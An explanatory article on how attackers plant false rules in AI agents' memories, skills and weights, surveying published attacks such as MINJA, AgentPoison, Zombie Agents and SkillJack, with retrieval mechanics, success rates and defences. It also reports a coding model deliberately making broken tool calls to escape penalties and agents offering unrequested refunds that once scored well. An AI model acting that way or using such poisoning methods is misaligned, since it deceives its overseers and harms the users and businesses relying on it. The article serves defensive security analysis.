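# Knowledge injection into the continual learning of AI agents, and why standard defences miss it

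## How agents learn after release, and what it means to plant knowledge in them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. It can search files, send email, run code or issue a payment, working step by step until the task is finished. Most agents run on a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers set during training) don't change after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own library of procedures, attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant retraining. An agent that relies only on a frozen model starts each task with nothing it learned from the last one.

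Developers have found ways for agents to keep learning after release. The agents keep notes on users, write down what worked, or send users' reactions back into training. Continual learning means persistent changes, called updates, to an agent during deployment, whether in its weights or in text that it stores and reuses.

After release, an agent can keep learning from the material it encounters in its work, much of it written by strangers. Planted knowledge is a fact, rule or behaviour that an attacker caused the agent to learn. It can keep affecting what the agent does long after the attack.

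An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might run a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The shop's policy is to refund within 30 days of purchase, once the returned goods have reached the warehouse. An attacker wants the agent to learn instead that a customer who reports damage gets the money at once and keeps the goods. This rule is false for this shop, but it is hard to catch, mainly because it doesn't look malicious and some real shops follow it.

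### The parts that can change

Five parts of an agent can take an update: the weights, the context, memory banks, the scaffold and the tools.

A developer changes the weights by training, either retraining the whole model or training an adapter, a small set of added weights (often LoRA, low-rank adaptation), while the main model stays fixed. The context is the text the model can read as it works. It normally empties between sessions, but many agents load the same files into it at every start, so an edit to one of those files lasts as long as the file does. A memory bank is a store of text outside the model that the agent searches for what looks relevant. Each piece of stored text that the agent can retrieve in later sessions is a memory record. The scaffold is the program around the model that sets the order of steps and determines when to call each tool. Tools include ordinary software and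 skills, which are reusable written procedures that the agent loads when a task seems to need them.

OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access to it, has several of these parts. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort its persistent files into three groups. One file holds learned facts and the owner's preferences. Four others hold the agent's persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules. A folder holds skills, as written instructions and executable scripts. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites them as it learns. An important difference for defence is that a script in the skills folder can run on the machine without the model ever inspecting the code, whereas a false line in the memory file does nothing until the model reads it and acts on it.

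### Four steps from an experience to a changed behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the learning loop as a formula. Let θ stand for everything in the agent that can change (they count model, memory, tools and workflow, the last being roughly the scaffold). Task number i leaves a trajectory τᵢ, the record of what the agent saw, reasoned, did and got back. It also leaves some feedback rᵢ, such as a rating. An update rule f then produces the next version of the agent:

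θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The designer looks for the f that makes the agent most useful over many tasks, and computes usefulness from the trajectories τ and the feedback r. Provenance, a record of where learned material came from and what it passed through, is not a separate input to f. An attacker who can shape τ or r therefore changes θ without needing direct access to it.

In a working product, f has four steps. The system receives experience, selects some of it, and turns the selection into a memory record, a skill or a weight change, which then shapes later behaviour. The false refund rule can pass through all four steps without any visible error.

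Planted knowledge might arrive in a message from a customer who reports a cracked kettle and mentions, as if it were common knowledge, that the shop does not want damaged goods back. The agent accepts this without checking and gives a refund, and the customer leaves a five-star rating.

The system next selects which examples to learn from, and the selection rule can itself be used to influence what the model learns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case with no attacker. Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, learns from its users, and its developers at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. By contrast, a system that collects successes will keep the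 kettle conversation, because it is short, resolved and highly rated.

The agent may then save a memory record that restates the customer's claim, or it may perform extraction, the step in which an agent turns trajectories into general lessons or skills. *SkillPoison* (2026) points to a weakness in extraction. When an agent repeatedly consolidates locally valid behaviour into reusable skills, the conditions under which the behaviour was right can weaken or drop out. For example, a human colleague may once have told the agent to let a customer keep a shattered glass jug because it was not safe to post. That decision was sound for the jug, but extraction can turn it into a rule for all damaged goods, which is the rule the attacker wants, even if nothing in the record is false. Some systems also consolidate what they extract into the model's weights, as Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) do with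 knowledge from users' trajectories in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*.

Three weeks later, somebody else reports a dented toaster. The agent retrieves the record, loads the skill, or responds using its new weights, and sends the money.

Shao and colleagues produced something close to this without an attack. Their service agent's memory linked refunds with good feedback, and the agent began to offer refunds that customers had not asked for. They wrote 40 cases across sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before over what served the user or the business in more than 60% of the cases. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an agent in real use would go wrong, though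 they report similar results from simulated conversations. But it means an attacker can reinforce a tendency the agent already has.

The attacker also does not need to break into the memory store. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a defence that writes its own security policies after it observes harmful trajectories. The attacker supplies a genuine harmful trajectory, and the defence generates and stores a bad policy that still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability. Access control on the memory store would not have helped, because the defence was authorised to write to it.

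### What makes an update hard to check

How much work a defender faces depends on how easily a person can read the update, how much it can change the agent, and how many users it reaches.

The shop's manager can open the memory store and read the false refund rule if it was saved as a memory record, but not if it was saved as a weight change, which is a slight shift across a great many numbers. Even with a memory record, the manager can spot the false rule only if the system displays it and they know the real policy. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the memory summary it shows users may omit details that ChatGPT can use.

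An update is bounded if it can change the agent only to a limited degree from the version the developer tested before release. A notes file with a size limit is fairly well bounded, and wiping it restores the tested agent. Training the agent's weights for months has no such natural limit, and the original test results apply less and less as it continues. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, similarly recommends memory because an operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining anything.

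*Membrane* (2026) compares memory writes with weight updates for a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A memory write takes one call to a language model and affects only the queries that retrieve the new record. A weight update from the same interactions requires training, redeployment and regression testing, and a small amount of training data can shift the guard's judgements broadly. The comparison slightly understates how far a text write can spread, because OpenClaw loads its memory file into every session, with no retrieval step to limit the reach of a false line.

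How far a false rule spreads depends on who shares the memory that holds it. If the shop's agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, an attacker corrupts only the agent that serves him, and the shop loses little. If all customers share one memory, the false rule applies to everyone who reports damage. Vendors still have reasons to pool memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and revises memory, combining lessons from several agents. A team can review the changes first or let them through automatically. A weight update to a shared model reaches every user of that model.

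### Who can supply the experience

*Forget to Improve* (2026) describes the basic exposure: an agent's memory "is writable by whatever it reads". Planted knowledge can also enter by other routes. The table lists five groups who can influence the first step and the access each needs.

| Who | What they supply | Access they need | The refund rule, by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of web pages and documents | Text that the agent reads while it works | No account with the agent; they must publish or send something that it will open | A forum post or supplier's leaflet misstates the shop's policy |
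| Users who ask | Messages, attachments, claims made in conversation | An ordinary account; other users are at risk only if the agent shares memory or trains on conversations | A customer mentions the rule as common knowledge |
| Users who rate | Stars, thumbs, acceptances, complaints | An account, and probably many where the developer pools ratings | A group of accounts rewards every refund given without a return |
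| Operators of training environments | Simulated tasks and the scores for them | A developer who adopts their environment | A simulated shop scores instant refunds as good service |
| Suppliers of shared skills and adapters | Finished procedures, scripts or weight files | A place to publish, and someone who installs the item | A returns-handling skill contains the rule |

Suppliers are unusual in that they hand over a finished update, so the agent does not have to select or generalise anything. Wang and colleagues count this route as successful every time, since installing a skill is itself the injection. Defenders also cannot expect the agent to screen what it takes in. When Shao and colleagues had agents take in external tools that looked appealing but contained malicious code, the agents failed to identify and reject them nearly 93% of the time.

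The table leaves out attackers who can already log in and edit the agent's files, because that is an ordinary break-in and ordinary security deals with it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Poisoning is corrupting what a system learns from, so that it learns something the attacker wants. All five routes can serve for it.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The refund rule described so far is barely a backdoor, because anyone who reports damage sets it off and the shop would soon notice the losses. It becomes one if the agent follows the real policy for everyone except customers whose orders contain some detail known only to the attacker. The shop could then send the agent a hundred test complaints and get a correct answer to each.

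In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions work only while they are in the agent's context, which empties when the session closes. To get the same effect in a later session, the attacker has to put the text in front of the agent again. Planted knowledge doesn't have to be reintroduced this way. In most of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran on OpenClaw, they planted the material in one session and triggered the harm in another, using a fresh request, with only the stored files carried over.

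Prompt injection can of course be the means of planting. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes an attack in which a document presents a rule as an organisational requirement. The agent has a memory tool whose own description tells it to save such requirements, so it saves the rule, and the rule takes effect in later sessions. (In more than half of the attack runs the agent searched the document store again later and so met the text a second time, which means that the memory record was not always working alone.)

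Attackers do not need hidden instructions either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares hidden instructions with false data on AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated workplaces, using agents built on GPT-5.2. It reports the attack success rate, which in work on planted knowledge means the share of trials in which the planted behaviour occurs, as each study defines it. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.2% of trials against an agent with no added defences, while false data succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of trials under every defence but one. These tests measured how agents act on what they read, not what they learn from it, but a made-up refund policy is the same kind of data, and a filter that looks for commands will find none in it.

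The idea is older than language models. Early spam filters learned from the mail their users marked as spam, so a spammer could pad messages with innocent words and make the filter treat those words as signs of spam. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam in two tests. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. From 2012 Battista Biggio and others used gradients, the same mathematics that trains many models, to compute attacks on classifiers. Researchers later planted backdoors in image classifiers, which could label pictures normally until a small mark appeared in them. The spam filter is still the closest precursor to today's agents, because it kept learning from strangers' mail after release.

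### What deployed products update

In late 2026, most of the learning that users of the big assistants see happens in stored text. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so text from people who have never used the account can inform its answers. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics during a conversation, keeps a separate memory for each project, and lets the user read and edit every topic. In both products, a saved memory can last longer than the chat it came from. If a company oversees Claude for its staff, the audit log does not record individual members' edits to memory.

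Cursor updates its Composer model's weights in a cycle of about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. It collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations and releases the result if nothing has got markedly worse. The signal is noisy, so training needs large batches. These should dilute any one user's influence, but Jackson and colleagues report no test of this against an attacker. Cursor also trains Tab, its autocomplete model, on the suggestions that users accept and reject, drawn from over 400 million requests a day.

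Some products do both. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on; by default it does not train on business workspaces. The nearest real counterpart to the shop's agent is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Fin's developers train its models on de-identified data from past interactions, excluding some customers, including those with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. They say that Fin also searches past conversations for answers. VentureBeat reports that Intercom used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on real resolution outcomes, and that Fin resolves two million queries a week. A false refund rule could enter an agent of this design through an old conversation that the search retrieves or through a pattern in the training data. Training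 could also reward the rule, because complaints that end in a refund tend to resolve quickly.

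## Planting knowledge through stored memories

A false refund rule in an old conversation costs the shop nothing until the agent retrieves that conversation and acts on it. The agent finds old conversations through a search that compares subject and wording but doesn't check whether the content is true. An attack on an agent's memory is therefore largely an attempt to make that search return the planted text.

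### How an agent searches its memory

When an agent saves a memory record, a small separate model called an embedding model converts the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new request arrives, the embedding model converts that too, and the agent compares the request's vector q with the vector m of each record, usually by cosine similarity:

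sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. The agent adds the k highest-scoring records to the context along with the request, where k is usually small. The three agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* fetched three, four and five records.

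The model treats the fetched records as its own past, typically as worked examples of how it handled similar requests, and it tends to repeat what it sees in them. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) calls this tendency the "semantic imitation heuristic". The paper also notes that memory systems rarely track provenance, so a record's similarity to the request is in effect treated as a sign of its reliability.

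Suppose the shop's agent has 5,000 records and fetches three at a time. A customer writes that her new toaster arrived dented. The table gives made-up similarity scores.

| Record in the shop's memory | Similarity to the toaster message | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: a customer reported a cracked kettle, got the money at once and kept the goods | 0.86 | Yes |
| A customer received a toaster in the wrong colour and exchanged it | 0.74 | Yes |
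| A customer asked how long the guarantee on a toaster lasts | 0.71 | Yes |
| The shop's policy: refunds within 30 days, once the goods have reached the warehouse | 0.58 | No |
| The other 4,996 records | below 0.58 | No |

The planted record makes up 0.02% of the memory, but it is one of the three records the model reads. It is also the only one of the three about damage, so nothing the model reads contradicts it. The real policy ranked fourth and was left out because its wording is not very similar to a complaint about a toaster.

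The same memory could also hold three genuine records of damaged goods, in which the customer sent the item back first. If these score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, the planted record drops to fourth place and the model never reads it. Another 5,000 records about delivery times would make no difference, because a planted record has to outscore only the records that lie close to the same questions. One planted record among thousands can therefore be enough, though a few genuine records close to those questions can keep the model from reading it.

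### Getting a record in, and getting it out again

An attacker has to make the agent store the false rule, and then make it retrieve the rule when the right question comes up. These aims pull against each other. Text that persuades an agent to save a false rule tends to be long and peculiar, and a long, peculiar record scores badly against a customer's ordinary question. Even a retrieved record does nothing if the model ignores it, so the chance of harm in a later task is a product:

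P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

A published success rate may refer to any one of these or to their product. A 98% rate for storage alone is much less alarming than a 98% rate for the product.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages separately on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model. The tests consisted of 93 runs, each a sequence of 3 to 35 tasks drawn from office work, travel, banking and messaging. The agent began every task with a fresh context and carried over only its memory. In the first task, one tool result, such as an email or a document, contained an instruction from the attacker, who did nothing further. The researchers repeated this with five open-source memory systems and used a language model to judge whether the planted text had survived in each.

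| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

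Failure to store the planted text rarely stopped an attack. Only Mem0 kept the text out with any regularity, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops much of the rest. Graphiti stored nearly everything, but its search returns short statements about relationships. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store contained the planted instruction word for word, but the search results did not include it.

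These figures are for an attacker who writes one text and doesn't revise it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revise the text over several rounds, using feedback from practice runs. The share of runs affected rose with every memory system, to between 30.1% and 71.0%. With Mem0, much of the gain came from storage, which rose to 77.4%. With Letta, retrieval improved only modestly, but the agent now acted on 64.1% of what it retrieved. An attacker who can practise on the same memory system therefore gains a good deal, and all five systems are free to download.

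Planted text can also multiply, because when the agent acts on a planted record, it saves a new record of the task that may repeat the false rule. With A-MEM and the revised text, a later copy appeared in about 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved any planted material. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several records that agree can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement, a danger that grows when an agent draws general lessons from its records.

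### What the attacker needs

The earlier attacks targeted models that are now well out of date, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Their assumptions about the attacker's access are more useful today, because a defender can check whether they hold for a given agent.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker can write to the agent's memory, because some agents use a store hosted by a third party or draw on sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They planted records containing a trigger, and tuned the trigger so that any request containing it maps to a region of the vector space far from all the ordinary records. The planted records are then the request's nearest neighbours, almost regardless of its other content. Requests without the trigger work as before.

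AgentPoison reports tests on a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and a health-record agent with 700 records, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The agents retrieved planted records in 81.2% of tests on average, and 62.6% of tests ended in the real-world effect the attacker wanted, such as a collision. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. With only one planted record, the retrieval rate was still 62.0%.

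The attack works only if the trigger appears in the request, and the attacker usually can't write other people's requests. This hardly matters in the refund case, because the attacker is the customer and writes the complaint.

Write access to an agent's memory is a strong assumption, and MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, doesn't need it. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, provided that the agent keeps one memory for all its users. For example, a hospital agent might store each question with the reasoning it used to answer, and the attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks a normal question about A and adds a plausible explanation that leads the agent to reason that A's data is now stored under B. The agent stores the question with this reasoning. He then asks similar questions, each with less of the explanation, and the agent retrieves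 the earlier records and reasons in the same way. Eventually the memory holds records in which the question looks normal and only the reasoning is false. These records score well in retrieval when a doctor asks a real question, which avoids the conflict between storage and retrieval.

Dong and colleagues tried this on a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the malicious reasoning appeared in response to 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of later, innocent questions about the victim. The rate for innocent questions ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital data to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Two of the agents stored every exchange, because their users could not easily tell whether an answer was right. The shopping agent stored only purchases that satisfied the user, but this gives little protection when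 the user is the attacker.

An attacker can plant memories without interacting with the agent directly. In Srivastava and He's attack, the attacker supplies a document, such as a software project's README file, that leads the agent to store invented accounts of successful tasks. In these accounts, the method that worked was skipping checks or uploading files to an outside server. The attack uses no trigger, so the agent can retrieve these records during any similar task. The agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter running on GPT-4o, searches its memory both by vector and by shared words and takes the top results of each, so a planted record has two chances of being retrieved. Srivastava and He report that a few planted records could make up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved during ordinary work.

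However, the agent in *MemoryGraft* runs code that it finds in documents, and that code writes the false records. An attacker who can already run code on the agent's machine has less need to tamper with its memory. The content of the records is more worrying, because a record of a false success gives a model an example to copy without containing any instructions.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assume only that the agent will read a web page that the attacker controls. They attacked two kinds of memory in agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The first, a rolling memory, keeps only recent events, so old text eventually drops out. Their planted instruction makes the agent return to the malicious page at every step, which puts the text back into memory, and it was still there after more than 20 rounds. The second is a memory that the agent searches. They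 attached the instruction to sentences on many common subjects, so that almost any request would be likely to retrieve a copy.

That second test favoured the attacker. The agent went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the malicious page, which an ordinary user's agent would not visit so often. It ended with about 240 copies of the planted text in a database of 3,000 entries.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent wrote its memories. It succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent saved its history word for word, about 12% when it saved reflections on what had happened, and roughly 3% to 15% when it refined its experience before saving. Saving reflections thus cut the success rate by about five-sixths, a useful reduction from a step that many agents already take. Yang, He and colleagues argue that rewriting is not a defence, because a malicious rule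 that survives it becomes permanent. They are right that 12% is far too high for an agent that can run commands on a computer.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants a record with a single message, but the attack requires the weights of the model that the agent runs on. One part of the message covers a topic broadly, so that later questions on the topic retrieve it. The other is a short string, tuned against the weights to force a fixed answer wherever it appears in a long context. On the memory system MemoryOS, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of questions on the topic and gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, or 35.6% overall. On another system, MemGPT, the overall figure was 18.1%. Three earlier injection methods never succeeded on MemoryOS, because the position of the planted text and the text around it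 kept changing.

The attack requires access to a model's weights, so it is mostly limited to agents built on open models. A string tuned on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 3B and 14B versions. A string tuned on the 1.5B and 7B versions together worked on the 3B version in 36.8% of the cases where the agent retrieved it, and on the 14B version in 64.2%. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the attack also relies on a memory that keeps the original wording.

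| Attack | Access it assumes | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues | Can write to the memory; a trigger must appear in the request | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 | 81.2% retrieval; 62.6% end to end |
| MINJA, by Dong and colleagues | Ordinary queries to an agent with a shared memory | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 98.2% storage; 76.8% of later questions about the victim |
| MemoryGraft, by Srivastava and He | A document containing code that the agent will run | GPT-4o | Planted records a large fraction of those retrieved |
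| Zombie Agents, by Yang, He and colleagues | A web page that the agent will read | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | About 77% with verbatim memories; about 3% to 15% with rewritten ones |
| InjecMEM, by Tian and colleagues | One message, plus the model's weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6% overall on MemoryOS; 18.1% on MemGPT |

The results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Comparing the access each attack assumes is more useful to a defender. Giving each customer a separate memory would stop MINJA unless the attacker takes over someone's account, an exception that Dong and colleagues mention. Separate memories don't protect against malicious content in an email or web page that the customer's own agent reads.

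### Memories that are already in use

MINJA's headline figures came from tests in which the agent's memory started with four records or none, and 30 or 50 harmless queries from other users were mixed in with the attacks. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, called these conditions idealised and repeated the attack on a health-record agent. When the memory started empty, they got similar results, with the attack succeeding in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When they put six honest records into the memory before the attack, four on general health queries and two about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0% respectively.

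The way this agent searches helps explain why six records produced such a steep drop. It fetches the three records closest to the query by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. A doctor's question about patient A differs by only a few characters from an honest stored question about A, but by more from an attack query that also names patient B. The two honest records about patient A could therefore fill two of the three places, much like the honest damage reports in the toaster example.

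Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference, but when the agent fetched ten records, the attack's success rate rose back to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama. Six honest records and four attack queries make ten, so the agent may have been reading its entire memory, including the planted records. For a defender, this suggests that a larger k gives a planted record more chances to be retrieved, but also brings in more honest records to contradict it.

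Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way, but they did not test one. Their evidence comes from a single pair of patients, two small models and a memory of six records. Two of those records concerned the right patient and seem to have protected the agent, so millions of records about other people might not help.

In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the attack also succeeded less often as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. Success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the hospital data where the attacker swaps patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the hospital data where he swaps medicines, and from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suggest that planted records are harder to retrieve in the patient data because its questions are short and much alike from one patient to the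 next. Chen and colleagues had added 700 records to the four that originally came with their health-record agent, because nearly every attack they tried did well against such a small memory.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a larger test, on GPT-5.6-Luna. Before the attack, they loaded each memory with about 50 past sessions (some 500 messages), and then gave the agent tasks from all four areas. Four of the five systems still stored the planted text more than 95% of the time, but retrieval fell to between 5.32% and 44.18% of later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 5.32% of later tasks with Memora, 4.66% with A-MEM, 2.58% with Mem0, 1.54% with Graphiti and none with Letta.

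The rates are higher when counted by run. The attack worked at least once in 45.16% of runs with Memora and 31.45% with A-MEM. The count by run matters more for an attacker who wants one large payment, because the planted rule has to work only once. Getting the shop to give away toasters all year would require the rule to work in a high share of later tasks. The experiment is also a fairly weak test of whether other memories crowd out the planted record. The old sessions were general conversations between users and assistants, taken from a separate benchmark, so few of them are likely to have covered the same subject as the planted record. A shop whose memory already holds hundreds of honest refund cases might resist the attack better, at least for refunds.

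Letta loads a core memory into every context, much as OpenClaw loads a memory file at the start of each session. Without the old sessions, planted text that reached this core still worked in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later, while its effect faded in the other four systems. With the old sessions in place, retrieval fell from 55.66% to 7.94% and the attack never worked. The researchers think existing memories influence what gets promoted to the core. If so, an agent of this kind may be most vulnerable when it is new, and a developer could reduce the risk by filling the core with checked material before release, though nobody seems to have tested this.

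None of the agents in these filled-memory tests screened what it stored. Filters can lower the rates, but they have their own weaknesses.

### Cases from products, and use by real attackers

Security companies have shown that memory attacks work on products as well as on research agents. Cisco demonstrated an attack it named MemoryTrap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Forcepoint has published a proof of concept. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, described how a prompt injection in outside content can poison an agent's long-term memory. These demonstrations show that a skilled person can carry out these attacks, but not whether anyone has used one against a victim.

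*Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security researchers, provides the clearest evidence that people are trying this. It describes attempts to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants for commercial gain. An assistant that has stored a company as a good source may keep favouring it in later conversations, long after the user has forgotten where the idea came from. If someone did this to the shop's agent, the planted record might say that one brand of kettle is the most reliable. No money would go missing and no customer would complain, so the shop would have little reason to look for the record.

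Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, cite that report and a May 2026 report by the security company Socket. Socket's report covers TrapDoor, a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through 34 software packages. Real attackers certainly ran TrapDoor, but because it spreads through software packages, it is weaker evidence about how often anyone poisons an agent's memory.

Little real-world use has therefore been documented, and the best-documented form is covert advertising. Every success rate given above comes from a laboratory. Attempts are much easier to observe than successes, because a researcher can find a malicious page or link on the open web, but only the user and the vendor can read any memory it leaves behind.

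## Planting knowledge through the lessons and skills an agent writes for itself

The Zombie Agents attack planted an instruction, which an agent can easily lose when it summarises its experience. An attacker who expects the agent to summarise can instead supply an experience designed to teach it the wrong lesson. Summarising then helps the attacker, because the agent's summary may be clearer and less suspicious than the original material.

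### How an agent turns experience into a skill

Either the agent's own model or a separate one, often called an evolver, extracts the lessons and skills. A system called SkillClaw pools sessions from many users, compares them with its current skills, and decides whether to revise a skill, create one or do nothing. It then sends any change to all users. Trace2Skill searches successful trajectories for methods worth reusing and failed ones for missing guidance, then merges the findings in stages. SkillOpt repeatedly edits a skill document and keeps the edits that do best on test tasks.

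Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, describe one round of this as an update to a skill bank S:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ⊕ E(F(Tₜ), Sₜ)

T is the pool of trajectories, F is a filter, E is the evolver, and ⊕ stands for merging the result into the existing skills. Their attacker controls only a few of the trajectories in T. The attack succeeds if the filter lets those trajectories through, the evolver attributes the outcome to the planted behaviour, and the behaviour survives into the finished skill. The second condition separates this from an attack on stored memories, where a record only has to resemble the request. An evolver selects behaviour that helped and would help again, so the attacker has to make the planted behaviour look like the reason a task went well.

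### Rewriting removes the suspicious wording

Suppose the attacker wants the shop's agent to send customers' details to an outside address. This is easy to spot if it is openly described in the trajectory as theft. But if it is described as a routine backup, the evolver may write a skill for backing up customer records, with a sensible name and a helpful description.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of disguise. They wrote 65 trajectories that gave an innocent purpose for a harmful action, such as sending data out or making an unauthorised transfer. Another 65 showed the same kinds of action in openly malicious words, and 20 were clean. The trajectories imitated an agent working with nine everyday apps. The team extracted skills from them with SkillX and with Anything2Skill, which can read a trajectory as a document or as a conversation. A language-model judge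 then labelled the disguised trajectories, and the skills extracted from them, as malicious or benign.

| Extraction system | Disguised trajectories that yielded a skill | Raw trajectories flagged | Extracted skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, conversation mode | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates how much the rewriting hid. SkillX split the 65 disguised trajectories into 264 skills, about four each, and some of those skills may contain only harmless steps. If each trajectory's harmful action had ended up in just one skill, a perfect judge would have flagged only about 25% of the skills. SkillX turned the openly malicious trajectories into 241 skills, and the judge flagged 27.0% of them, or 65 skills. That equals one per trajectory, though the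 match may be a coincidence. The judge flagged only about 30 of the skills from the disguised trajectories, which suggests that the disguise roughly halved detection.

Anything2Skill's document mode wrote roughly one skill per trajectory, so this objection applies less to its fall from 100% to 44.4%, though only 27 trajectories yielded a skill. It wrote no skills from the openly malicious trajectories, so an attacker would need the disguise to get any skill written.

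Much of the disguise comes from a skill's name and description. When Ying and colleagues showed the judge only the content of 30 disguised skills from SkillX, it flagged 36.7%, compared with 10.0% when the names and descriptions were included. For the 30 skills from Anything2Skill, the rates were 46.7% and 26.7%. Reviewers would therefore benefit from reading what a skill does before reading its name and description. The same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did all the extracting and judging, and a stronger judge might be misled less often.

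Extraction also separates a skill from its source. SkillX stores skills apart from the trajectories they came from, so a skill can remain after its trajectory is deleted. Ying and colleagues ran 25 tasks in which a harmful skill might come up. The system selected a harmful skill in 10 of them before they deleted the source trajectories and in 8 afterwards. Ying and colleagues therefore report that 80% of the attacks persist. Because the deletion did not change the skill library, the drop from 10 to 8 may be ordinary variation between runs.

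The skill route was weaker than putting the poisoned trajectory directly into the model's context, which worked in 17 of the 25 tasks. But if the shop's manager finds and deletes the attacker's conversation, that ends only the direct route, and the agent still has the refund skill it wrote from the conversation.

### Generalising drops the conditions

As in the example of the shattered glass jug, extraction can also produce the false refund rule from entirely true records. Suppose the jug conversation is one of three in which the shop's agent correctly let a customer keep damaged goods.

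| What happened | Why the waiver was right |
|---|---|
| A glass jug arrived shattered; the agent refunded it at once and asked for nothing back | Broken glass is not safe to post |
| A kettle arrived with a scorched plug; the agent did the same | The maker had recalled that model and told owners not to return it |
| A cheap whisk arrived bent; the agent did the same | Return postage would have cost more than the whisk |
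| **Extracted skill:** when goods arrive damaged, refund at once and let the customer keep them | No reason survives |

The immediate refund appears in all three conversations, while each reason appears only once. A model generalising from them can easily keep the refund and drop the reasons. A manager who checked the conversations would approve all three refunds. The attacker could have produced these conversations by ordering goods that were likely to justify the exception.

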